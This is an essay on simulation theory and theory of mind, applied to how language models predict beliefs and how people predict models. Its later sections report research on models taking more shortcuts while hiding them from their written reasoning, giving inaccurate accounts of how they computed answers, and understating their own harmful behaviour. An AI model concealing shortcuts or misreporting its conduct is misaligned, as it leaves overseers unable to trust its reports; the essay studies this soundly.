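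Heal replied that Jack at least understands the logical words in Pam's beliefs, such as "unless". So Nichols and Stich replaced those words too. They borrowed from John Searle's story of a man who answers questions in Chinese by following rules for symbols he does not understand. Jack learns only that after members of another sect have accepted a sentence with * in the middle for more than three days, they come to accept a second sentence that begins with %. He can then predict which sentence a believer will accept next without understanding either sentence.

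The examples show that someone can predict a belief without understanding it. They do not answer the argument from the frame problem, because Jack's informants have already solved it for him by telling him the few beliefs that matter and leaving out the rest. A real believer would have thousands of other beliefs, perhaps including one that bekongs are powerless during a full moon. Someone who shared the religion would know whether to take the moon into account, but Jack would not.

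### Finding the starting beliefs

Even if Heal's argument is sound, it covers only part of mindreading. To predict that the doctor will order more tests, you first have to know that she has heard about the patient's ancestry and has read about the rare constitution. Heal discusses only how people predict someone's later thoughts and actions from mental states they already know about. She sets aside how they learn about those states from the person's surroundings and behaviour, which she considers an importantly different question.

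The frame problem arises there too, because every action has many true descriptions. A man running down the street is trying to catch a bus, but he is also wearing out his shoes and heading north. To explain what he is doing, you first have to settle on a useful description, and for that you need to know about buses, timetables and how people behave in streets. Neither a law about desire nor an off-line decision supplies that description. This part of the frame problem is therefore as much a problem for simulation theorists as for their opponents.

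Much of the knowledge people use at this stage is not about minds, but some of it is, such as the principle that people usually know about what happens in front of them and not behind their backs. Heal's argument gives no reason to think that people do without principles like this.

### Two ways to program a mindreader

Programmers had to choose between something like simulation and something like a theory long before language models. In *Simulative Reasoning, Commonsense Psychology and Artificial Intelligence*, Barnden compares the options with an example. A program has the information that Xavier believes both that Mike is tall and that if Mike is tall, then Sue is short. It has to infer that Xavier probably believes that Sue is short.

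In what Barnden calls simulative reasoning, the program works like Barker's ProtoThinker. It removes "Xavier believes" from both statements, draws the conclusion as if the beliefs were its own, and then puts "Xavier believes" back. The alternative is to give the program one of Churchland's laws, that anyone who believes that *P*, and believes that if *P* then *Q*, will believe that *Q*. The program must then apply this law to Xavier, Mike and Sue, and reason about Xavier's beliefs at every step. Barnden argues that simulation is more efficient, and that its advantage grows with the length of the chain of reasoning, because the program removes and restores "Xavier believes" only once. The law is also too strong unless the programmer adds "probably", since nobody believes everything that follows from their beliefs.

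Neither program would have coped with the example of the doctor. A programmer chose the two facts about Xavier, both of them relevant, so the programs didn't have to work out which facts mattered. Simulation avoids the need for a theory of how Xavier reasons, but it relies on the program's existing ability to judge relevance, and programs of this kind had very little.

Barnden also doubted that a neural network could do the job in a new way. Networks had shown some promise in reorganising simple structures, but with nested ones, such as a conditional inside a belief, they had shown promise only when they carried out conventional symbolic processing. Language models, which are neural networks, can now easily answer questions like the one about Xavier.

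### False-belief tests of language models

Psychologists often test children's understanding of other minds with stories about false beliefs. Michal Kosinski adapted these stories for language models in a paper that first appeared in February 2023. In one of them, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She reads the label, but she has never seen the bag before and can't see inside it. The model has to complete sentences about what is in the bag and what Sam believes is in it. One of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models, from November 2022, completed about nine in ten of the false-belief tasks correctly.

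Tomer Ullman replied within weeks in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023). He made small changes that should reverse the answer. In one version the bag is transparent, in another Sam can't read, and in another a friend she trusts has told her what the bag contains. The model still continued as if Sam believed the label. Ullman argued that failures like these should count for more than a high average score.

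The transparent bag is a simpler version of Heal's example. One added fact makes the label unimportant, just as the patient's ancestry makes the negative test unimportant. A model that has learned to connect misleading labels with false beliefs can do well on the standard story and miss the added fact. Anyone who thinks about what Sam can see will notice it at once.

Kosinski's final version, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2024), used much stricter scoring. Each of its 40 tasks had one false-belief story, three similar stories in which the person's belief was true, and reversed versions of all four, in which the popcorn and chocolate changed places. A model solved a task only if it correctly answered all sixteen questions about the eight stories. The GPT-3.5 model that had done well before solved 20% of the tasks. GPT-4, as of June 2023, solved 75%, which Kosinski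 compared to the performance of six-year-old children. He suggested that the ability might have emerged as a by-product of better language skills.

James Strachan, Dalila Albergo and colleagues compared language models with 1,907 people in *Testing Theory of Mind in Large Language Models and Humans* (2024). GPT-4 did as well as people or better at recognising false beliefs, hints and misdirection, but did badly on faux pas. In a typical faux pas story, a visitor tells her friend the curtains are horrible, not knowing that the friend has just bought them. GPT-4 recognised that the remark was hurtful. When the researchers asked whether the visitor knew the curtains were new, it tended to answer that the story did not give enough information. When they asked whether it was more likely that she knew or did not know, it chose the right answer. Meta's Llama 2 appeared to beat people on the original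 question, but follow-up tests suggested that it was simply inclined to say characters did not know things.

Strachan and colleagues also tried altered false-belief stories like Ullman's. The GPT models did poorly, but people also failed about half of the alterations. So a model can make such mistakes without working differently from a person, and an ordinary false-belief test is a poor measure of whether someone notices what is relevant.

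These results are now mainly of historical interest, since much more capable models have replaced all the ones tested. But the pattern of errors is still evidence about how the tested models made their predictions.

### Does a model use a theory or its own knowledge?

A language model might predict what Sam thinks in two ways. It might have learned general patterns about what people believe and do, which would be a theory of mind in the broad sense that Stich and Nichols use. Or it might use what it knows about bags, labels and popcorn, adjusted for what Sam has seen, which would be something like co-cognition. The models learned from text full of both kinds of information, so they could easily do both.

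In one story from *SimpleToM* (2024), by Yuling Gu, Oyvind Tafjord and colleagues, a can of crisps has mould inside, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the till. OpenAI's GPT-4o nearly always answered correctly that Mary was unaware of the mould. But it correctly predicted behaviour, such as whether she would pay for the can or report it, in only 49.5% of stories, and correctly judged whether behaviour such as paying was reasonable in 15.3%. When the researchers reminded the model of its own answer about what Mary knew and prompted it to reason about her state of mind, the two scores rose to 93.5% and 94.7%.

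The model seems to have treated the mould as a reason for Mary to act, although it could say that she did not know about the mould. This resembles an egocentric error and fits Gordon's view that a simulator leaves facts in place unless there is a reason to remove them. A theory-theorist could say that the model has a rule for attributing ignorance and a separate habit of connecting mould with complaints. Either way, the model had the right information about Mary's mind but used it only after the researchers made it relevant.

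Alex Wilf and colleagues borrowed directly from simulation theory in *Think Twice* (2023). In their method, SimToM, a language model first reduces a story to the events that a character knows about, then answers a question about the character from the shortened story alone. If someone moves an apple while Anne is out of the room, the model cuts that event before answering where Anne will look for it. The method improved the scores of several models without further training.

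SimToM's success suggests that the models could already draw the right conclusions once they had the right facts, as Heal would expect. But the first step, removing the events that Anne missed, requires the judgement that people do not know about events they did not witness or hear about. That judgement is about minds, and it helps to settle the starting beliefs that Heal leaves out of her argument.

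In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024), Wentao Zhu, Zhining Zhang and Yizhou Wang trained simple classifiers on models' internal activity as the models processed short stories. In one story, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk and does not see a colleague swap it for almond milk. The classifiers could tell whether a statement was true according to the character and whether it was true in the story. When the researchers altered the activity along the directions they had found, the models' answers about beliefs changed considerably, which suggests that the models used this information and did not merely contain it.

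However, separate records of what Noor believes and what is in the pitcher are not evidence for either side, because a simulator and someone who uses a theory both have to keep their own beliefs apart from the other person's. The two sides disagree about how the model gets from one of Noor's beliefs to the next.

Nikhil Prakash, Natalie Shapira and colleagues traced part of the process in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025). They gave a version of Llama 3 short stories, such as one in which Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee. They found that the model gives each character, object and drink an internal label that records its order in the story, and stores the labels of a matching character, object and drink in the same place. When asked what Bob believes is in the bottle, the model uses the labels for Bob and the bottle to find the label for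 the drink, then uses that label to retrieve the word "beer". The researchers tested this by copying internal activity from one story into another and checking whether the answer changed as they predicted.

If the story adds that Carla can see what Bob is doing, the model produces another label that connects the two characters and uses it to include what Bob did in the information it retrieves about Carla's beliefs. If she can't see him, the right answer is that her belief about the bottle is unknown.

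This looks like a small piece of theory, because a single internal state functions as the principle that people know about what they see others do, and interfering with that state changes the answers that depend on the principle. Philosophers who define tacit knowledge by its pattern of causes ask for this sort of evidence. The labels also work much like pointers in a conventional computer program, so Barnden may have been partly right that a network would have to reproduce symbolic processing to reason about beliefs.

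But the task requires no knowledge of beer or bottles. The labels would presumably work just as well if Bob filled a kong with nsisim, so the model is in much the same position as Jack. The story contains only a few facts, and who can see whom is explicit. The study therefore explains how one model keeps track of who knows what in very simple stories, but not how a model would predict that the doctor will order more tests.

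An experiment could test that more directly. Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues showed in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) that they could change a single fact stored in a model, making it place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Researchers might change what a model stores about the measles test, then ask it what a doctor in a story will conclude from a negative result. If the model's predictions about the doctor change along with its own answers about measles, it is using the same knowledge for both, but if only its own answers change, it has a separate store of information about what doctors think. The first result seems much more likely, because storing the same medical knowledge twice would serve little purpose. That result would rule out a theory of mind that works without the predictor's own beliefs, but it would not distinguish Heal's view from a theory that uses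 them.

### Does learned mindreading refute Heal?

If Heal's second premise is that nobody can state a theory of relevance, language models do not refute it. Engineers trained a network on an enormous amount of text, and it became sensitive to what matters in a story without anyone stating such a theory. A model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, are finite and could be printed out. But nobody could learn from the printout why Henry VIII matters to a diagnosis, so the weights are not a theory that a human being could know.

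The models do weaken one of her reasons for rejecting a tacit theory. She found it incredible that people could acquire a solution to the frame problem in childhood, and she compared this with the failure of attempts to write one down. Language models learn from examples to do things that their designers cannot state in rules. This makes it less incredible that a child could learn that way, though a model learns from far more language than any child hears. Churchland expected something like this when he suggested that people store prototypes in networks rather than laws in sentences. A theory-theorist who accepts his broad use of "theory" can no longer be dismissed just because nobody can write the theory down.

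It does not follow that people, or models, have a separate theory of that kind, because the models learned to continue text about everything, including measles and doctors. As far as anyone knows, no model is good at predicting what experts will conclude about a subject but bad at answering questions about the subject itself. This modestly supports Heal's claim that thinking about thoughts is an extension of thinking about their subject matter. The support is only modest because researchers have not tried very hard to build such a model, and because Heal's claim was about people.

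So the most plausible view of a language model is close to the one that Heal and Carruthers nearly agree on for people. On this view, the model uses its knowledge of a belief's subject matter to work out what follows from the belief, and some learned principles about minds to work out who believes what. Heal's argument applies only to the first ability, so the eliminativist can still challenge the second.

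The models' success gives little support to either eliminativists or their opponents. A model trained on records of witch trials might predict very well whom the villagers would accuse next, although there are no witches. Similarly, a model that predicts what people will say about Sam's beliefs has learned how people use the word "belief". Its accuracy is evidence that this use follows a pattern, which eliminativists have never denied.

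## How much theory is needed to adjust for differences between people

Suppose your firm has offered your colleague Helen a two-year job in Singapore, and you want to predict whether she will take it. You would accept at once, but you enjoy flying and nobody depends on you, whereas Helen is afraid of flying and supports her sick father. If you imagine getting the offer yourself and expect Helen to do what you would do, you will probably be wrong.

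Simulation theorists and their opponents agree that you have to adjust for these differences, but disagree about what guides the adjustment. If you always need a theory about people to make it, simulation does little to defend folk psychology against eliminativists, because people differ in most of the cases where a prediction is worth making.

On Gordon's account, you treat facts as shared by default and adjust only when you notice a relevant difference. Some differences are in the other person's situation, such as Helen having a sick father, and you can often imagine being in that situation. Others are in the person herself, such as a fear of flying, and it is less obvious how to imagine those.

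The philosopher Shaun Gallagher doubts that simulation can handle so much variety in people's motives and beliefs. He thinks it may show you only what you would be like in the other person's situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia replies that people see and reason in much the same way, and that where they differ, they often do make the mistake Gallagher describes. This is a good reply as far as Helen's reasoning goes, but it doesn't explain how someone who enjoys flying could get the prediction about Helen right.

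### Where the adjustments come in

A simulator can adjust for differences between people by changing the inputs to her own decision-making or by correcting its output. The table shows one way of predicting what Helen will do.

| Step | Stage | Generalisation that could be false |
|---|---|---|
| You take the salary and the long flight as facts for Helen too | Choosing inputs | None, if you just leave shared facts in place |
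| You pretend to want to look after your father, because Helen drives hers to hospital every Thursday | Choosing inputs | People who do this much for a parent usually want to |
| You work out who would drive him if you left | Running the process | None |
| You pretend to dread the flight | Choosing inputs | A fear of flying is much like some fear of your own |
| You weigh the promotion against your father and the flight, and decide to stay | Running the process | None, though Helen may weigh them differently |
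| You remember how rarely people turn down promotions, and become less sure | Correcting the output | People usually accept promotions, even inconvenient ones |

You don't need generalisations about people for the steps in which you run your own reasoning. To work out who would drive Helen's father to hospital, you think about his appointments and who has a car.

You use most of the generalisations when you choose the inputs. Helen may drive her father every week out of love, or out of duty while longing to get away, in which case she might readily take a job in Singapore. You can't work out by simulation alone which motive to pretend to have, just as you couldn't work out why John was teasing Mary. You might rely on what you know about Helen, for instance that she talks about her father fondly, or on a belief about why people in general look after their parents.

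The inputs are harder to choose when a person's decision depends on other people's. Whether Helen goes may depend on whether her brother would take over, which may depend on what he expects Helen to do. Spaulding, following José Luis Bermúdez, argues that simulating several people whose decisions depend on one another would require far too much computation. You would probably use a rule of thumb instead, such as "Helen's brother never helps."

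Stich and Nichols use "theory" broadly enough to cover even a rule of thumb like this. Whether or not we call them a theory, the generalisations in the table could be false, and an eliminativist needs to know how much else we would have to reject if they were.

### Where hybrid accounts put the theory

Most people in the debate now accept a hybrid account, which combines simulation with stored theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia divides these accounts into those that rely mainly on theory, such as Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich's (2003), and those that rely mainly on simulation, such as Goldman's (2006) and Heal's (2003). For eliminativism, the proportion of theory to simulation matters less than which steps the theory guides.

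In *Mindreading*, Nichols and Stich give imagination a central role in understanding other people. They propose that the mind has a separate workspace, the Possible World Box, for what a person supposes without believing. They had explained in *A cognitive theory of pretense* (2000) that a supposition in the box can have the same content as a belief. For example, Helen believes that she has a sick father, and you can suppose in the same terms that you have one.

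Carruthers lists the other parts of the model in a review of the book. Separate mechanisms detect what Helen perceives, what she wants, and how her beliefs differ from yours. You use the Possible World Box to build a description of the world as she sees it. If she has not heard that the firm would pay for a nurse, you leave the nurse out, and the mechanism that normally removes your outdated beliefs keeps out whatever no longer fits, such as your belief that her father would be well looked after. Your own inference mechanisms then work out what else Helen believes, and your own planning mechanisms work out what she might do. A "coordinator" manages the process.

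On this account, you seem to use the stored information mainly to detect what Helen wants and believes, that is, to choose the inputs. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory of Mind*, Goldman likewise admitted in 2006 that a predictor may use theory to select the imaginary inputs before feeding them into her decision-making. So although the two accounts belong to opposite families, they describe your prediction about Helen in nearly the same way. Goldman also thought it unreasonable, at that stage, to demand a precise answer about how large a part simulation plays.

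Heal divides the work differently, using simulation for rational transitions and theory for other causes. Helen's fear could involve either. If she thinks planes are dangerous, you can think about danger yourself and predict that she will avoid them. But she may know that flying is safer than driving and still be unable to board. Her reasoning then doesn't explain what she does, and you need to know what phobias do to people. You use that knowledge to replace part of the simulation, or to overrule its result if you simulate her deciding to board, rather than just as an input.

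Perner's division cuts across the others. He distinguishes simulating the *content* of someone's thoughts from simulating her *attitude* to that content:

- In content simulation, you go through thoughts with the same contents as the other person's.
- In attitude simulation, you go through the same mental states, with the same attitudes as well as the same contents.

Perner illustrates the first kind with an example from Stich and Nichols. Sven believes that all Italians like pasta and learns that Maria is Italian. You can work out that he will think Maria likes pasta, just as Vincent worked out where Yvonne thinks her keys are. Perner points out that if Sven only wished that all Italians liked pasta and that Maria were Italian, you would expect him to wish that Maria liked pasta. The attitude makes hardly any difference to the reasoning. Similarly, Helen may believe that her brother has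 to work on Thursdays, or only fear it. Either way, you can work out that if he had to work and she left, her father would miss his treatment.

If a woman believes that her brother will take over, she may go, but if she only hopes so, she may not. You can't predict her decision without knowing which state she is in. Perner doubts that people can simulate states like knowledge, belief and pretence precisely enough to tell them apart. He thinks you have to decide in advance which of them you are simulating, and that you need a theory to do so.

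He supports this with experiments on children. In one story, John puts some chocolates on the top shelf and goes out, and somebody moves them to the bottom shelf. Perner asked 30 children aged about five where John would say the chocolates were, and 70% correctly answered that he would say the top shelf. Perner also asked whether John would say that he knew where they were, and only 33% correctly answered yes. A child who imagined being John should have found both questions equally easy, because from John's point of view the chocolates are on the top shelf and he knows it.

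Gordon suggested that the children let their own doubts about John's knowledge influence their answers. Perner replied that such doubts should trouble older children more, whereas the younger ones made the mistake. The results suggest that these children were not simulating John when they answered the second question, but they are weaker evidence about adults, who find that question easy.

Perner makes an exception for emotions. When he imagines a seedy-looking character following him down a dark alley, he gets a creepy feeling and his heart beats faster. He doesn't need a theory to know that someone in that position would be afraid. This doesn't help much with Helen, because when you imagine a long flight, you look forward to the films. You could instead imagine standing on a high ledge and attribute that feeling to her, but then you have to assume that she feels about planes as you feel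 about ledges.

Some evidence from brain damage also suggests that people can recognise an emotion in more than one way. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that people with Huntington's disease have difficulty both feeling disgust and recognising it on other people's faces, although they can see normally and know what disgust is. They can still attribute disgust from visual evidence other than a face. The philosopher Luca Barlassina concludes that both simulation and theory contribute to recognising disgust. This seems plausible, but recognising disgust is much simpler than predicting whether someone will move to Singapore.

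### Acting a part

Gordon thinks much of this adjustment needs no theory, because you can play the other person as an actor plays a character. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of predicting how an acquaintance will vote. One candidate seems the obvious choice to you. Then you remember things the acquaintance has said, and perhaps how he dresses, what he eats and what he does for fun. You try to use these details to play him, as an actor uses a script, and the person you now imagine in the voting booth may choose the other candidate.

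You can play Helen in the same way. You remember that she gripped the armrests on a short flight to Edinburgh, went to Rome by train, and telephones her father every lunchtime. You imagine having these habits, read the letter from Singapore, and find yourself making excuses. You do this without applying a law about people who fear flying, though you may have used generalisations such as "Helen takes the train when she can". The Stanford Encyclopedia argues that such generalisations describe behaviour, not the inner workings of the mind. They can be false, and if Helen took the train to Rome only because it was cheaper, you have misjudged her, but that has no bearing on whether anybody has beliefs.

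This is a fair description of how people often imagine someone they know well. But they may still be using a theory, because a theory can influence a performance without the actor noticing. Someone who thinks that fearful people are weak-willed will probably play Helen as weak-willed and predict that she will give in as soon as her manager insists. The Stanford Encyclopedia says that a simulator can justify the details of her performance by evidence, so she could correct her portrayal by watching how Helen behaves in meetings, but she would first have to notice the mistake.

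Acting is harder when the other person has a disorder you know nothing about. Suppose Helen develops one such disorder, the Capgras delusion. She says that the man in her father's house looks exactly like her father but is an impostor. You play the part as well as you can. If an impostor were living in your father's house, you would call the police, stop driving the man to hospital and search for your real father. You would certainly not leave for Singapore before you had found him. But some people with this delusion live peacefully with the supposed impostor and never look for the missing person. Helen might go on driving the man to hospital every Thursday, and she might turn down the job because he needs her.

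Gordon could answer that you played the part badly because you knew too little about Helen. Once you have seen her making tea for the impostor, you can play someone who says one thing and does another. An actor preparing for the role would also spend time with patients. That is true, but you still have to work out the Singapore case from what you saw her do with the tea. If you can't make sense of how Helen combines what she says with what she does, you can only expect more of the behaviour you have seen or ask a doctor what people with the delusion usually do, and both rely on a generalisation. Acting therefore seems to work better for Helen's fear, which you can build up from your own fears, than for her delusion, and Heal would presumably agree.

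The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests another way for Gordon to resist a hybrid account. He argues that thinking of something as having a mind means thinking of it as another "I", whose place you could imagine taking. If so, even a doctor's theory of delusions makes sense only to someone who can simulate, and what looks like a hybrid is really a version of simulation theory. This may not be right, since someone might use a theory of inner states to predict behaviour without thinking of them as the states of an "I". And even if Gordon is right about what understanding the doctor's theory requires, the theory could still be false.

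### What a refutation could reach

If people use both simulation and theory to predict what others will do, eliminativists can attack the theoretical part of folk psychology. The rest is protected only from the charge that people's predictions rest on a false theory of mind.

| Claim | What it rests on | If it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "She'll realise that her father would miss his treatment." | Sheltered: your own reasoning about cars and hospitals | You have the facts wrong, or Helen reasons differently |
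| "If she won't fly, she'll ask about ships." | Sheltered: your own reasoning about travel | As above |
| "She drives him every week, so she must want to." | Exposed: a rule of thumb about carers | We find her another motive, such as duty |
| "Nobody that frightened ever gets on the plane." | Exposed: information about phobias | We correct the information |
| "She hopes her brother will help, but she doesn't believe it." | Exposed, if Perner is right: a distinction between attitudes | We have misread Helen, or the distinction itself is mistaken |

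The claims about carers and phobias are easy to refute, but refuting them would not help eliminativists. As with the mistake about why Susan left the building, the correction would still describe what people want and believe.

The claim about hope and belief is different, because on Perner's account people need a theory to tell one attitude from another. Simulation protects your claims about the contents of Helen's thoughts, which eliminativists have less reason to attack. The first claim in the table also depends on an attitude, because realising something involves believing it. An eliminativist could accept your reasoning about cars and hospitals and still deny that Helen realises anything. The eliminativist could also accept that you use your own inference and planning mechanisms, as Nichols and Stich propose, and object only to the parts of their model that sort Helen's states into beliefs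 and desires.

Nichols and Stich may have an answer, because they think people don't need a theory to recognise their own attitudes. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes their proposal, a monitoring mechanism copies a belief, such as that the flight is long, into the frame "I believe that …" and stores the result as a new belief. A false theory of mind could not distort this result, because the mechanism doesn't use one. Perhaps people learn the difference between believing and hoping from their own case and then apply it to others.

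This answer has several problems. Goldman asks how the mechanism distinguishes beliefs from desires when it copies them. If each attitude had its own mechanism, we should expect brain damage to leave some people able to report their beliefs but not their desires, which Carruthers and a colleague find implausible. In his review, Carruthers adds that the mechanism would not be as simple as Nichols and Stich suppose, because it would have to search millions of stored beliefs, and the beliefs in use at any moment are probably spread across many systems. The proposal also assumes that people have beliefs to copy, so it can't be used to answer someone who doubts that they do.

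So an eliminativist should attack the distinctions between attitudes rather than the generalisations about carers and phobias. She might begin with Helen's delusion. People normally expect a belief both to show in what someone sincerely says and to guide what they do. Helen sincerely says that her father is an impostor, but this conviction hardly guides what she does, and philosophers disagree about whether delusions like this are beliefs at all. If what people sincerely said never had much to do with how they acted, it would be hard to maintain that anyone had beliefs in the ordinary sense. But what people say usually does fit how they act. Most people who say that it is raining, for example, also take an umbrella.

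Scientists might still find that different brain states lie behind sincere speech and action, and that these states usually agree but sometimes disagree. That would do more than correct a generalisation, because it would show that a single category was really two. Similarly, mineralogists found that jade was two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite, but nobody concluded that jade didn't exist.

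## Whether people can simulate a language model

Suppose Helen uses a language model as an assistant. On Monday she tells it she is afraid of flying. On Friday she opens a new conversation and asks it to plan a trip to Rome, and it suggests a morning flight. If you had predicted its answer by imagining yourself as her assistant, you would probably have been wrong, because you would have remembered her fear and looked up trains.

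Goldman thinks a simulation is accurate if the simulator starts from the same states as the other person and uses a similar process. Either condition can fail when a person simulates a language model, and the failure is easy to miss because the model writes like someone you could simulate.

### What the model starts from

A language model's output depends on the text in its context and on the weights it learned in training. Conversations do not normally change the weights, so on Friday the model has no information from Monday unless the company that runs the assistant saves notes and adds them to the new conversation. The company may also add instructions that Helen never sees. To simulate the assistant, Helen would have to ignore what she knows about Monday and allow for instructions she hasn't read.

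The model may also have more information than you can imagine having. Readers constantly predict the next word, so psychologists have used language models to study reading. Oh and Linzen (2025), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, report that as models have become better at predicting words, they have become worse at explaining how people read. They attribute this to the models' vast training data and their better memory of both that data and the text in view. If you imagine reading a ninety-page contract, you will probably have forgotten the fourth page by the end, but the model may still remember it.

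To simulate a language model, a person also has to consider what engineers trained it to do. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024. Given the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", the model continued with "Pickleball". When a user asked it which sport Michael Batkin plays, it apologised and said it could find no record of him. The model apparently knew nothing about him in either case. But training a model to continue text rewards guessing, and further training had taught this one not to guess when it answers as an assistant. If you imagine someone asking you about a stranger, you will predict the apology but not the guess.

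It is also unclear whose starting states you should copy. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) had two models reason about questions such as how likely a certain player was to be the werewolf in a game of Werewolf, where one player secretly has that role. Each model reasoned about the same question five times, and each time the researchers then asked it several times for a probability. About half of the variation in a model's answers to a question depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. So if Helen asks the same question in two conversations, the assistant may settle on different answers, and there may be no single answer to what "the model" thinks.

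Helen may not discover that she is wrong about what the assistant knows. Suppose she had told it on Friday that she was taking a lot of luggage, and it had suggested the train for that reason. She would have thought it remembered her fear, and would have trusted it to remember next time.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

Heal's simplest example of co-cognition is predicting someone's answer to a sum by doing the sum yourself. This works for language models too. If you add 36 and 59, you get 95, and so does Claude 3.5 Haiku. But Lindsey and colleagues traced how it did the sum and found that it did not use the method children learn at school.

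The researchers built a more readable copy of the model out of "features", components that each tend to respond to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 9. They then worked out which features affected which others, and found that the model added 36 and 59 by two parallel routes. One estimated the size of the answer, combining a number near 36 with a number near 60 to get a sum near 92. The other found only the last digit, using the memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. The two results together gave 95.

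The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The researchers found the same features behind the answer in that conversation as before. They suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, and separately learned to do them.

If you had simulated the model by adding in columns, you would have predicted its answer correctly, and its explanation of how it got there would have matched yours. You would have had no reason to suspect that Goldman's second condition had failed. When a question has one correct answer, two very different processes can both reach it, so a correct prediction is weak evidence that your process resembles the model's. The difference is more likely to appear in mistakes. A child who forgets to carry the 1 gets 85. A model that overestimated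 the size of the sum might get 105, which would be a strange mistake for someone adding in columns.

Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they have tried, and that the readable copy is imperfect. But they checked some of their conclusions by altering the original model. For example, the feature for 6 and 9 also helps the model date volume 36 of a journal that began in 1960. When they replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the model changed the year from 1995 to 1998.

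Researchers have found unfamiliar methods of addition in other models too. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark report that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a kind of helix, and propose that the models add by a method resembling the movement of a clock's hands. Goodfire's *a geometric calculator* describes a model that splits addition into several smaller problems and solves them at the same time. To add 6 and 8, it finds the remainders that the sum leaves when divided by 2, 5 and 10, and combines them.

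Sometimes, however, a model reaches its answer by steps that are familiar to people. When Lindsey and colleagues asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it represented Texas before it answered Austin. When they replaced its representation of Texas with one of California, it answered Sacramento. They also described a pregnant woman with high blood pressure, a headache and abdominal pain, and asked which other symptom to check. The model represented pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition that nobody had mentioned, and suggested asking about her vision. A doctor might well think of the same condition and ask the same question.

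People and models can also make similar mistakes. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) compares people with 46 language models on everyday problems. Both are good at saying that soup on the stove gets warmer, but worse at saying that soup on the table gets colder. A person might therefore predict a model's mistake by making the same mistake.

So Goldman's second condition seems to hold for some tasks and fail for others, and you can't tell which from how easy the simulation feels. This is less of a problem for Heal, because co-cognition does not depend on similar mechanisms. The sum of 36 and 59 is 95 whatever method is used to add them, and that is enough to predict what a competent adder will say. But co-cognition can't predict errors that come from the method, and Heal never intended it to.

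### Reading a model's reasoning

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. If that text shows how they reach the answer, people can read the process instead of guessing at it. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which sentences in such a text the model depends on.

Researchers took texts that two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, had written while solving easy arithmetic problems. They removed one sentence at a time and had the model write a later sentence again. If the new version meant something different, the later sentence had depended on the missing one. Eighty people then answered 50 questions in which they had to pick, from four sentences, the only one that a later sentence depended on.

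In one example, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the model writes "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct choice for the earlier sentence that led to this one is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without it, the model would have begun with a sentence about what to find first. An obvious but wrong choice is the earlier sentence that repeats these facts from the problem.

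People chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Nobody got more than half the questions right. Participants who knew more about AI or took longer did no better. On 25 of the questions, at least half the participants chose the same answer, but that answer was right for only 40% of these questions. Participants therefore often found the same wrong explanation of the model's reasoning convincing.

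The test may make people look worse than they are. The model still had the original problem, which gave the length of the sprints, so it did not need the sentence that repeated it. A person solving the problem would not have needed that sentence either. The researchers also did not test how well people do with reasoning written by other people. But the result suggests that people can easily follow a model's reasoning without knowing what the model relied on.

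Training can also make the written reasoning less informative. In October 2026, Google gave an example in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), which described its safety work on a new model. In one small training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. According to the model's safety card, as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26% during the run, while words connected with shortcuts became 61% less frequent. The share of shortcuts that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

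In a comparable run where the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This suggests that the penalty caused the change in the first run. Someone who read the reasoning from late in that run and imagined thinking those thoughts would have found fewer signs of shortcuts than at the start, even though the model was taking more of them.

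You could ask a model directly what it would do. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) compared models' predictions of their own behaviour with what they did in nine tests, such as whether they would give in to pushback or lie under pressure. The correlation was only 0.04, and it rose to 0.24 when the models could see the exact test questions. But models that saw the questions did just as well, with a correlation of 0.28, when they predicted what "capable AI agents in general" would do. They also understated their harmful behaviour when they answered about themselves.

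Blandfort and Pawar conclude that the models' self-reports mostly reflect a theory of AI assistants, with a bias in the models' favour. Bem thought people explain themselves in a similar way, and the shoppers who chose garments were also wrong about themselves. Inaccurate self-reports therefore don't distinguish models from people, but they do mean that asking the model isn't enough to repair a failed simulation.

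### Guessing what else a model can do

People often have to judge what a language model can do from a few of its answers. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) measured how they do this. Each participant estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements across 79 kinds of task, including law, mathematics and moral reasoning.

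For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimates. When they did, another program could partly predict the changes from the questions. In one example, Llama 2 correctly answered a question about how much people save when their income rises. Participants who saw this became more confident that it could solve a simple arithmetic problem, but it got the problem wrong. Llama 2 also kept track of the players' positions in one football problem but failed on another with almost the same wording.

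These are reasonable inferences about a person, since someone who understands economics can usually add and subtract. Vafa and colleagues point out that the same inferences could make a more capable model perform worse in practice. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and another can also do advanced calculus but not basic calculus. People may use the first only for arithmetic, but trust the second with all of mathematics and so get more wrong answers from it.

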